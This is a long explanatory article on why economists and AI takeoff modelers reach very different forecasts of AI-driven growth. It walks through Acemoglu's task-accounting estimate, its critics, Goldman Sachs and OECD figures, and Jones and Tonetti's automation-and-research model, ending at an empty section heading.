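# Why economists and AI takeoff modelers disagree about economic growth

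## The forecasts and the ideas needed to compare them

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Artificial intelligence (AI) might raise that rate, and since 2023 economists, banks and AI researchers have published estimates of how much. The estimates run from under 0.1 percentage points a year to 30% a year or more. Many of the high estimates come from takeoff modelers, researchers (often outside economics departments) who build quantitative models of how quickly AI could transform research and the economy.

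The low-end forecast usually cited is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a 2024 Nobel laureate. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) adapts Acemoglu's method and extends it to 2075. It comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that studies US fiscal policy. For the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) does a related calculation that adds the links between industries.

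Goldman Sachs has published two very different estimates of AI's effect on growth. Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani published the famous one in March 2023. Later that year the bank added a much smaller estimate to its GDP forecasts and explained it in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measured how automation contributed to past US growth and projected it forward. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, asked what happens as machines approach the ability to do every human task, which is how they define artificial general intelligence (AGI). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built the simulation *GATE* (2025), which starts from effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted upward for better algorithms.

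| Forecast | Date | Quantity | Region | Horizon | Condition | Points a year from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2025 | Level of TFP: up 0.66% | US | 10 years | AI profitably does about 5% of tasks | 0.07 |
| Arnon | Sept 2025 | Level of TFP and GDP: up 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | US | 10 and 50 years | AI spreads much as earlier digital tools did | 0.15 to 2035; 0.07 to 2075 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Nov 2024 | Yearly TFP growth | US | 10 years | Varying adoption and capability | 0.25–0.6 |
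| Goldman Sachs, GDP forecast | Oct 2023 | Yearly GDP growth | US | 2027–2034 | Gradual adoption | 0.1 rising to 0.4 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | March 2023 | Yearly labor productivity growth | US | 10 years, start undated | Businesses have adopted AI widely | Just under 1.5 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | March 2026 draft | Yearly growth in income per person: 2.5% by 2075 | US | To 2075 | AI continues past automation | 0.5 by 2075 |
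| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | March 2026 draft | Same: 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 | US | To 2040 | Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer sector | About 4, then 7.6 |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | March 2024 | Yearly output growth: about 2% | Stylized advanced economy | Open-ended | Some tasks always remain too hard to automate | None above trend |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | March 2024 | Yearly output growth: 18% in the long run | Same | Full automation within 20 years | Machines can do every task | About 16 |
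| Epoch AI, GATE | March 2025 | Yearly growth of world output: 2 to 20 times the recent 3% | World | Roughly a decade of automation | Enough effective compute automates any task | About 3 to 57 |

Economists disagree with each other in this dispute. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and Andrei Potlogea, who worked on GATE, lectures in economics at Edinburgh. Jones and Tonetti's slow case barely departs from trend, but in their fast case income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The more cautious economists also disagree. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure.

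Takeoff modelers do not always believe their models' results. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, has written that 30% average US growth over the next ten years is not a personal prediction (quoted in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call GATE's default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

Korinek and Suh use the same equations to get growth of about 2% a year in one scenario and 18% in another, so they don't belong at one end of the table either. The scenarios differ in whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty that machines can eventually pass.

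### Putting the figures on one scale

The last column of the table is the change in level divided by the number of years or, for forecasts of total growth, the growth rate minus the trend, which is about 2% for the United States and 3% for the world. Some comparisons omit one of these steps. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu and Korinek, which is 18 divided by 0.71, the TFP gain in an earlier draft of Acemoglu's article. But the 0.71% accrues over ten years and the 18% is annual, so the yearly ratio is about 250. Cunningham's table makes a smaller error by listing the 18% as excess growth, though it is total growth.

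Labor productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, normally rises by more than TFP because better technology makes additional machines worth buying. Filippucci and colleagues report that 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity growth, a ratio of about one and a half. At that ratio, the 1.5 points of labor productivity growth from Hatzius and colleagues correspond to about 1 point of TFP growth.

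The same Goldman Sachs report also put the eventual gain in global GDP at 7%. Hémous (2025), in a published discussion of Acemoglu's article, compares that 7% with Acemoglu's 0.66%, which makes the gap look more than tenfold. Acemoglu's GDP estimate, which MIT Sloan gives as about 1% over ten years, is a closer match. The gap is then about sevenfold, though the 7% is still for the world and the 1% for the United States.

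The forecasts are still conditional after this arithmetic. Korinek and Suh took their 20 years from the upper end of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, and the 18% follows only if full automation arrives. Epoch AI likewise describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts that depend on the model's assumptions, not as its own view of the future. Subtracting the 3% trend from GATE's total is also rough, because the model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI, which is part of that trend.

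Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points apply to a decade that begins once AI adoption is widespread, so without that condition the figure suggests much higher growth than the bank expects in the early 2030s. In its forecast with dates, companies take years to adopt AI, and the contribution to US growth is only 0.4 points in 2034. The bank's broader outlook, *What is the US economy's potential growth rate*, puts potential growth at 2.3% in the early 2030s.

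Jones and Tonetti's fast case calls for caution because they label their draft preliminary. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, apparently from another version of the paper.

### What a growth rate does over time

An economy growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. At 10% it doubles in about 7 years, and at 30% in about 2.6. Over a decade, 2% growth makes an economy 1.2 times as large, 10% growth 2.6 times, and 30% growth nearly 14 times. Potlogea and Ho liken 12% growth to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century, so individual countries have grown at rates in the middle of this range.

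Researchers commonly use "explosive growth" to mean output growing at about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent world rate. The phrase can mislead because an economy growing at a constant 30% has a constant doubling time. Growth that keeps accelerating is a stronger condition, since each doubling takes less time than the last. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, output would double in about 12 years at the 2030 growth rate and in under 8 years at the 2040 rate.

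It also matters whether AI changes the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose an economy on a 2% trend grows at 3% for ten years and then returns to 2%. It ends the decade about 10% above its old path and stays that far above it, which is a level effect. If growth instead stays at 3%, the economy is 63% above its old path after 50 years, which is a growth effect. The first ten years are identical in both cases, so economists can't distinguish them using output data from that decade.

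Arnon's forecast is almost entirely a level effect. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and fades as adoption levels off, leaving a lasting addition of a little under 0.04 points. Someone could therefore accurately quote the forecast as 0.2 points a year (the peak), 0.15 (the average to 2035) or 0.07 (the average to 2075).

### Productivity and tasks

TFP growth is the part of output growth that added workers, machines and buildings don't explain. Say output rises by 3% in a year when the workforce grows by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%. If labor earns two-thirds of income and capital one-third, the added inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of the growth (two-thirds of 1, plus one-third of 3). The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth, which includes better technology and organization and anything else the statisticians failed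 to measure.

To connect AI with TFP, most of these researchers use a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and either people or machines do each one. If there are ten tasks that cost the same and AI halves the cost of one, total costs fall by 5%, and TFP rises by about as much. Even a large improvement in a small part of the economy therefore raises overall productivity only slightly, at least until AI spreads to other tasks or speeds up research.

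The forecasts therefore depend heavily on the automated share, which can mean either the share of tasks that machines could do or the share they actually do. Arnon estimates that AI could do work that accounts for 40% of labor income, but that firms will find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of that work, which leaves just under 10% of GDP. Acemoglu's 5% is also a share that AI can perform profitably. Potlogea and Ho report growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated, but they mean tasks that AI is capable of doing, so their 30% is not directly comparable to Acemoglu's 5%.

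Models also differ in where the automated share comes from. Korinek and Suh assume how fast the frontier of automation advances, which economists call exogenous automation. Automation is endogenous when its path is derived inside the model, as in Jones and Tonetti, who derive it from research, and GATE, which derives it from investment in computing and algorithms.

### Substitution and the Baumol effect

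The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take two tasks of equal weight, in amounts a and b. The standard formula for output is

Y = [½·a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Start with one unit of each task, so that output is 1, and let machines improve only the first.

| σ | Output if the first task improves tenfold | Output if it improves without limit | Model with this value |
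|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | Jones and Tonetti |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | Korinek and Suh |
| About 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | GATE default, from Potlogea and Ho |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | None of these |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, every task is essential, and a task that does not improve sets a ceiling on output. Economists call such a task a weak link, or a bottleneck. In Jones's example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. All three models have weak links, including the two with the fastest growth. They differ in how high the ceiling is and how soon machines take over the tasks that set it.

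The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, describes the same constraint in terms of spending. Suppose people at first split their money evenly between manufactured goods and nursing care, and always buy the same amount of care for each unit of goods. Productivity rises by 10% a year in manufacturing and stays flat in nursing. Overall productivity grows by nearly 5% in the first year. But goods keep getting cheaper relative to care, so after ten years nursing takes 72% of spending and overall growth has fallen to 2.6%. After twenty years nursing takes 87% and overall growth is 1.2%, even though manufacturing productivity is still rising by 10% a year.

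Filippucci and colleagues subtract an effect of this kind when the gains from AI stay concentrated in a few industries. In Arnon's analysis, shifts between industries have the opposite effect. The industries most exposed to AI already had faster productivity growth, and their rising share of the economy produces the lasting 0.04 points. Whether the effect is positive or negative depends partly on whether people buy so much more of the cheaper services that their total spending on them rises.

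### Ideas that get harder to find

None of the arithmetic so far lets AI improve technology itself. For that, growth models include a research equation. Jones and Tonetti make the yearly addition to the stock of ideas, Q, proportional to research effort, R, multiplied by Q^φ. They set φ at −2, a value from earlier research. Dividing by Q gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth of ideas = constant × R / Q³.

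Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research effort has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. For ideas to keep growing by 1% a year, effort must grow by about 3% a year indefinitely. If φ were 1 instead, a research force of fixed size could keep growth constant.

Economists call a model with φ below 1 semi-endogenous. In such a model, growth comes from research, but steady growth requires ever more research. Cold Takes' *Past and future of economic growth paper* points out that this requirement might explain why science seems to be slowing down. As long as people do the research, research effort cannot outgrow the population forever, so population growth limits the long-run growth of income per person. Machines that did research would loosen that limit. With φ at −2, if research effort grew 30% a year, ideas could grow about 9% a year.

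## Acemoglu's estimate: a small gain from a small share of tasks

Acemoglu reasons that savings in a small part of the economy raise overall productivity only slightly. He estimates a modest gain from AI because he expects it to take on only a small part of the economy's work over ten years, and because experiments have found moderate savings on that kind of work.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the formal version of this reasoning in 1978. It applies to a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs produce twice the output. If technology improves slightly in some tasks, TFP rises by the sum, over all tasks, of each task's share of GDP times the cost saving in that task. Acemoglu groups the affected tasks together:

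TFP gain = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks.

The formula has no term for how firms respond to lower costs, because those responses add very little when the savings are small. Cheaper customer service should lead a firm to offer more of it, or to move some of its staff into sales. But competitive firms have already put workers and machines where they are worth most, so the last person hired in sales adds about as much value as the last person hired in customer service, and moving one of them gains almost nothing. The benefit from such moves grows roughly with the square of the cost saving.

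To a first approximation, the productivity gain doesn't depend on whether AI replaces workers or helps them work faster, or on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so Acemoglu can estimate it without settling either question.

How small does a change have to be? Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, the value Acemoglu adopts elsewhere in the article. If the cost of a share s of the economy's work falls by a fraction π, and firms adjust fully, output rises by a factor of

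1 / (1 − s + s·√(1 − π))².

With Acemoglu's inputs (s = 4.6%, π = 14.4%), this exact calculation gives a gain of 0.69%, against 0.66% from Hulten's formula. If AI eliminated the entire labor cost of the same tasks, the exact gain would be 3.0% and the formula's 2.5%. The formula is a good approximation here because the affected share is small. With a 90% cost saving on half of all tasks, the formula gives 45% and the exact calculation 131%, so the formula is poorly suited to forecasting anything close to full automation.

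### The calculation

Acemoglu estimated the share of work exposed to AI using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 judge how much of each of 19,265 tasks in O*NET, a database of US occupations, could be done by language models and the software built on them. Acemoglu kept the tasks in which AI could do more than half of the activities, and weighted occupations by their total wages. The exposed tasks came to 20% of wages, which he treated as 20% of GDP.

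Firms will not find it worthwhile to automate everything that AI can do. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) found that for computer vision (software that interprets images), automation would be worthwhile in 23% of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu applies this figure to all kinds of AI because he had no similar estimate for language models, though he admits that doing so is not a harmless assumption. He concludes that 4.6% of the economy's tasks would be worth automating.

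Acemoglu bases his estimate of cost savings on two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT let professionals finish short writing tasks 40% faster, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer service staff 14% faster. The average of the two is 27%. He left out a third experiment, by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because it tested one narrow task for which the tool had extensive training.

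These are savings on labor, and labor makes up only 53.5% of costs in the industries where the exposed tasks are. The overall cost saving is therefore 27% × 0.535, or 14.4%. The full calculation is

20% × 23% × 27% × 0.535 ≈ 0.66% over ten years.

Small changes to the inputs still leave the estimate below the high forecasts. Adding the programming experiment raises the gain to 0.89%. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10% a year, automation would be profitable in about 30% of exposed tasks and the gain would be about 0.9%. Acemoglu gets a GDP gain of 1.16% by assuming that the capital stock grows in proportion, and up to 1.56% with a large investment boom. He doesn't count the additional GDP from such a boom as a gain in welfare, since people consume less to fund the investment.

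Acemoglu calls 0.66% an upper bound, partly because firms take time to reorganize and partly because fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. But Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that more than half of the firms had already invested in AI. The two samples are not comparable, and the investments may be small, but the 2019 figure is no longer a useful guide to adoption.

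### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu also argues that the experiments overstate AI's benefits because they tested tasks that are easy to learn. He calls a task easy if success is observable and depends in a simple way on the action taken. Examples include boiling an egg and confirming the identity of someone locked out of an account. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder because the cause may depend on many past events, and there is no large, reliable record of correct diagnoses from which a model could learn.

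For hard tasks, a model has to learn mostly from what people do. Without a clear measure of success, its developers can't easily tell which people are experts, so Acemoglu expects the model to perform near the human average. An employer gains much less from that than from raising every worker to the level of the best.

To estimate how much exposed work is hard, Acemoglu and his research assistant sorted 500 exposed tasks by hand and trained a statistical model to sort all 4,089. It put 73% of the work, weighted by wages, in the easy category. For hard tasks Acemoglu assumes a labor saving of 7%, which is half the saving in the customer service experiment and about a quarter of his 27%. The gain then falls to

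(3.3% × 14.4%) + (1.3% × 3.7%) ≈ 0.53%.

The 7% saving on hard tasks is a guess, as Acemoglu more or less says, but it has little effect on the result. If that saving were zero, the total would still be about 0.48%, and if it were as large as the saving on easy tasks, the total would be 0.66%.

### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI can raise productivity and includes two in his estimate, automating tasks and helping workers with tasks they still perform. He leaves out what he calls the deepening of automation, in which AI improves work that machines already do, such as automated quality control. He reasons that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over.

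Acemoglu also leaves out new tasks and products, although he says they could in principle matter more than all the cost savings. He argues that they are hard to measure and that the technology industry is focusing on automation and advertising instead. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* quotes him as saying that nobody knows yet where the new tasks for people will come from.

Some new tasks may also do harm. In Acemoglu's rough illustration, based on social media, online advertising and computer security, AI adds 2% to GDP but lowers welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. His main estimate includes neither number.

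The estimate also leaves out faster science, because Acemoglu thinks AI is unlikely to produce large scientific advances within ten years. He writes that he can't completely rule out AI quickly transforming the whole economy, and that the article does not address that possibility.

In June 2024, Goldman Sachs asked Acemoglu why his forecast was so far below the bank's. He answered that the difference had more to do with timing than with the technology's ultimate promise. In the same interview, he said he was open to AI revolutionizing scientific work over 20 or 30 years, with people still in charge (Nathan and Grimberg 2024, *Gen AI*). His small estimate is therefore compatible with large effects later.

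### Larger answers from similar accounting

Haskel and Corrado call the method "task accounting" and note that most recent forecasts use it. The estimates they cite still range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year. Because the method is mostly multiplication, readers can see where the estimates diverge.

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but replaced three of his four inputs. Arnon also kept the formula, but added an adoption schedule and let some inputs rise over time.

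| | Exposed share | Part worth automating | Labor cost saving | Labor's share of costs | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.66% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% over ten years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% at first | 25%, rising to 40% over decades | Not stated | 1.5% by 2035 |

Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's because they use larger values for the share of tasks exposed to AI (by a factor of 3), the share of those tasks worth automating (2.2), and the cost saving (1.5). They took their labor share of 0.57 from Acemoglu's April 2024 draft. The published article uses a different labor share, which explains why its estimated gain is 0.66% rather than the draft's 0.71%.

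Their strongest objection is to the 23%, which Svanberg and colleagues calculated at current costs. Using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI gets no cheaper in that time. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs have been falling by 22% a year. At that rate, automation would be cost-effective in about half of the exposed tasks within a decade. Acemoglu answers that firms also need data and programmers, so the cost of performing a task with AI falls more slowly than the cost of computing.

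That is a fair reason to choose a number below 50%, but not to keep 23%. Still, raising the figure to 50% while keeping Acemoglu's other inputs gives a gain of only 1.4% over ten years.

Aghion and Bunel have weaker support for their estimate of the exposed share. Their 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities an occupation requires, not its tasks. The study did not measure shares of GDP, so they assume the GDP share would be similar. The inputs they consider defensible give estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's at the bottom of the range. They also compare AI with earlier technologies: it would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the boost from information technology in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 if it matched the boost from electricity in 1920s Europe.

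Arnon objects instead to how Acemoglu read the data behind the exposed share. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into categories and gave each category a score. The category for tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90% scored 0.5. Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do exactly half of the work, so he dropped the whole category. Arnon keeps it, which is the main reason for an exposed share of 40% instead of 20%. Arnon seems to be right, and this correction alone would double Acemoglu's result to about 1.3%.

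OECD researchers have raised their estimate since 2024. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects the gains for 65 US industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, up from a maximum of 0.6 in their earlier range. Its appendix averages seven studies to get a 37% productivity gain per task. In Acemoglu's formula, that figure would yield only 0.9% over the whole decade, so most of the gap between the OECD estimate and Acemoglu's must come from something else. The speed of adoption may be one source. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a policy brief on the same research, gives a range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labor productivity growth for countries such as the United States, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI.

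According to *AI Economics* (2026), the AI company Anthropic also got a higher estimate, 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, by applying the same framework to records of how people use its model Claude.

Goldman Sachs's estimate is further from Acemoglu's, with an equivalent TFP gain of 9.2% against his 0.53%. Joseph Briggs, one of the bank's economists, replied to Acemoglu in the issue that Nathan and Grimberg edited, and attributes over 80% of the gap to two assumptions. First, Goldman Sachs expects AI to automate 25% of all work tasks once firms have fully adopted it, against Acemoglu's 4.6%. Second, it counts the output of displaced workers who find jobs in new occupations, and the value of new tasks for everyone else.

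Putting 25% into Acemoglu's formula gives 3.6%, so a large part of the 9.2% depends on new work. Briggs's evidence for new work is that 60% of American workers have occupations that did not exist in 1940. That shows new work has followed technology in the past, but not how much AI will create or how soon. Briggs concedes that many exposed tasks may not be worth automating even within ten years, which is close to Acemoglu's view.

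### Tabarrok's criticism

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok accepts the multiplication as a reasonable estimate of the savings from automating some tasks, but objects that Acemoglu presents it as an estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy after setting aside the channels that could matter most. Tabarrok points out that Acemoglu dismisses the deepening of automation in a single sentence, though electricity and better steelmaking produced very fast growth by improving work that machines already did. The technology behind chatbots also helps run robots and detect card fraud, so it isn't limited to tasks that people do. Tabarrok complains that Acemoglu puts numbers on harmful new tasks but not on useful ones. He also doubts that exposure estimates and experiments from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 will hold for ten years.

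The economist Tyler Cowen made a related criticism of the draft. He argued that a new product can be worth far more to people than a small saving on something they already buy, because they previously couldn't buy it at any price. Cowen also expects AI to drive the least productive firms out of business, which would raise average productivity even if the cost of a given task didn't change.

The best reply is that Acemoglu set out to estimate the effects of foreseeable AI over ten years. He says he did not try to forecast what would happen if machines could do all work, so neither his figure nor a model of full automation is evidence against the other. This also answers much of the complaint about science, since discoveries take years to reach the economy.

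The calculation leaves out better industrial software, new products and cheaper AI, all of which can arrive within ten years. Acemoglu still describes his result as "no more than" 0.66%, which is justified only if these missing channels add almost nothing. His article gives reasons for leaving them out, but no estimate of their size. The calculation is more convincing as an account of what the AI of 2023 could save on existing work than as a ceiling on productivity growth to 2034.

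In The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), Acemoglu suggested that automating roughly 40% of a typical worker's tasks would make a difference. Arnon estimates that AI could do work that accounts for 40% of labor income. Much of the gap between Arnon's 40% and Acemoglu's 4.6% therefore depends on how soon firms find the work worth automating.

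## Jones and Tonetti: growth that speeds up slowly

Acemoglu counts what firms save when AI takes over a task. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, both growth economists at Stanford, a firm saves nothing at that moment. The benefit comes over the following decades as the machine improves, and part of it pays for research, which Acemoglu leaves out. Growth can therefore accelerate in their model, in some cases without limit, but it does so slowly because people continue to do essential tasks.

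Jones and Tonetti first measured how much automation contributed to US growth after 1950, then ran the model forward. Several of the paper's numbers changed between the January draft and the March 29, 2026 version.

### Machines that keep improving

Suppose a worker can weld a car door for $25. A machine can do it for $30, and that cost falls by $1 a year. The firm switches to the machine when that cost reaches $25, so at first it saves nothing. Ten years later the machine does the job for $15, and the firm saves $10 on every door.

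Jones and Tonetti accordingly split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead.

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks, plus any improvement that comes from neither people nor machines. The machines' lead is how much faster, in percentage points a year, machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. This lead adds to growth in proportion to capital's share of income, which averaged 35% in US private business from 1950 to 2023.

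Official statistics report neither baseline growth nor the machines' lead, but both can be worked out from the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. That left the workforce with fewer tasks, so each of these weak links got more labor. With σ at 0.3, this raises labor's productivity by 1.7% divided by 0.7, or 2.4% a year. Output per unit of labor, adjusted for labor's changing share of income, grew by only 2.3% a year. Baseline growth is therefore −0.1%, and the machines' lead has to account for all of the 1.2% yearly growth in TFP, which requires a lead of about 3.6 points. The lead is also above 3 points in each of the five industries they studied, and reaches 9.5 points in computers and electronics.

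People have barely improved since 1950 according to the TFP figures, which already exclude gains from education. Jones and Tonetti guess that, without a computer, today's college graduates would not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than graduates were in 1950.

These estimates are minimums if the tasks firms automate need at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as chess, is often easy for machines. If firms had automated tasks that needed little labor, the true lead could be smaller than 3.6 points.

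If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, capital's share of income would have dropped almost to zero instead of reaching 42% in 2023. Machine work would have become so cheap that nearly all spending went to human work, which is an example of the Baumol effect. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines would have improved just as fast with no new tasks to take over, though they acknowledge that researchers would probably have shifted their efforts.

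Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti at Princeton, attributes around half of past growth to automation. That share depends heavily on the starting date. Freezing automation in 1987 instead of 1950 removes 57% of TFP growth in the motor industry, 50% in retail and software, and 20% in computers.

### Asking ChatGPT how much work machines do

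Nobody keeps statistics on the share of tasks that machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to comb through the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. The tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do. It then estimated how much of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and the authors took a simple average. In private business, the share of tasks that machines actually did rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. (Acemoglu's 4.6% is much smaller because it covers only the additional work that AI would take over in ten years.)

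In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The instructions for the motor industry contain a line about the fraction of farms that had automated each task, evidently left over from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to get margins of error.

They also checked the case where the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate. Baseline growth in private business then rises from −0.1% to 1.1% a year, and the machines' lead falls from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1. Their table omits the share of growth lost by freezing automation in this case, but with capital's share at 35%, a lead of 0.1 points explains only about 3% of TFP growth. Since 0.1 is a minimum, automation could still have mattered much more, but the accounting would no longer show it.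 The 87% therefore depends almost entirely on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate.

The choice of σ matters less. If σ is 0.1, the lead is still at least 2.2 points, and freezing automation removes at least 57% of TFP growth. If σ is 0.5, freezing automation removes 134% of TFP growth, so productivity would have fallen.

There is also better evidence that σ is low. Computing power has become millions of times more abundant since the 1970s, but the share of US business income that went to computers and related equipment rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

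### How automation feeds research

In the forward model, part of each year's output goes into research. Research produces ideas, which make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. Machines then take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. Research draws on the same output as everything else, so automating production also automates research.

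Two calibrations differ mainly in how much machines gain from new ideas. The slow case matches the history of private business, while the fast case assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Gain in machine productivity from 1% more ideas | 4.13% | 9.96% |
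| Human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Φ, the strength of the feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income in 2040 | 3% above trend | 2.4 times trend |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

People improve by 0.5% a year in both cases, a figure the authors say they chose by introspection. The simulations begin in 2020, when growth in the fast case is already twice the actual trend, so the dates in that case are better read as years since such a change began.

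Jones and Tonetti infer that influences other than people and machines have been subtracting about 0.6 points a year from productivity growth, and their slow case also assumes that this drag fades to zero. Removing it would by itself add about 0.6 points to growth. Growth in the slow case rises by only 0.5 points in the 55 years to 2075, so some of that rise comes from the fading drag and would happen even if automation never sped up.

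### When growth explodes

Φ is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output rises by 1%, through the research and the additional machines that the output pays for. In the slow case, 1% more output buys 1% more research. Ideas get harder to find, so the stock of ideas grows by only a third of 1%. Each 1% of new ideas makes people 0.5% more productive and machines 4.13%. The gain from machines gets a weight of 0.57, which is capital's long-run share of income (36%) divided by labor's (64%). Together:

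Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) ≈ 0.95.

When Φ is below 1, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before, and growth settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth in income per person = population growth × Φ / (1 − Φ).

With the population growing 1% a year, that comes to 19% a year, but the economy takes a very long time to get close to it. When Φ is above 1, each trip adds more than the last, and income becomes infinite at a finite date. Jones and Tonetti define explosive growth this way, so constant growth of 30% a year would not qualify.

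Weak links delay the explosion even in the fast case. A simplified version of that case reaches infinite income in 23 years, but the full model takes about 40.

At 0.95, Φ is so close to 1 that small changes determine whether growth explodes. If capital's long-run share were 38% instead of 36%, Φ would be 1.01, and Jones and Tonetti had it above 1 in their January draft. Yet the forecast for the next few decades hardly changed, because growth changes slowly whenever Φ is near 1, on either side. Forecast income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January draft, 13% in the March version and 15% in Jones's May slides. The forecast for the fast case changed more, with growth in 2040 going from 9.6% in the March version to 13% in the May slides.

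Φ also depends on ChatGPT's estimate. The authors give an approximation that uses measured quantities:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth.

For private business this is (0.5 + 2.4) / 3, or about 1. If the automation rate were half as high and nothing else changed, it would be about 0.6, well short of an explosion.

### The last tasks

Past data can't show whether machines will ever be able to do the tasks that only people have done so far. Jones and Tonetti therefore run each calibration three times, with different assumptions about how automation ends.

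In one run, machines can eventually do every task. Capital's share of income rises to 100%, production needs only machines, and growth explodes in both calibrations. In another, 3% of tasks always need people. Output still rises a great deal as machines take over the other 97%, but labor's share of income then climbs toward 100% and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

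Their baseline lies between the two. The share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, and capital's share stays near 36%. This is the run in which the outcome depends on Φ, so growth settles at 19% in the slow case and explodes in the fast one.

In the slow calibration, all three paths look the same for about 75 years, so people who disagree about whether machines will eventually do everything could accept the same forecast for this century. In the fast calibration, that disagreement matters within a few decades, because income becomes infinite before 2060 in two of the runs and never does in the third.

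### Jones's essay

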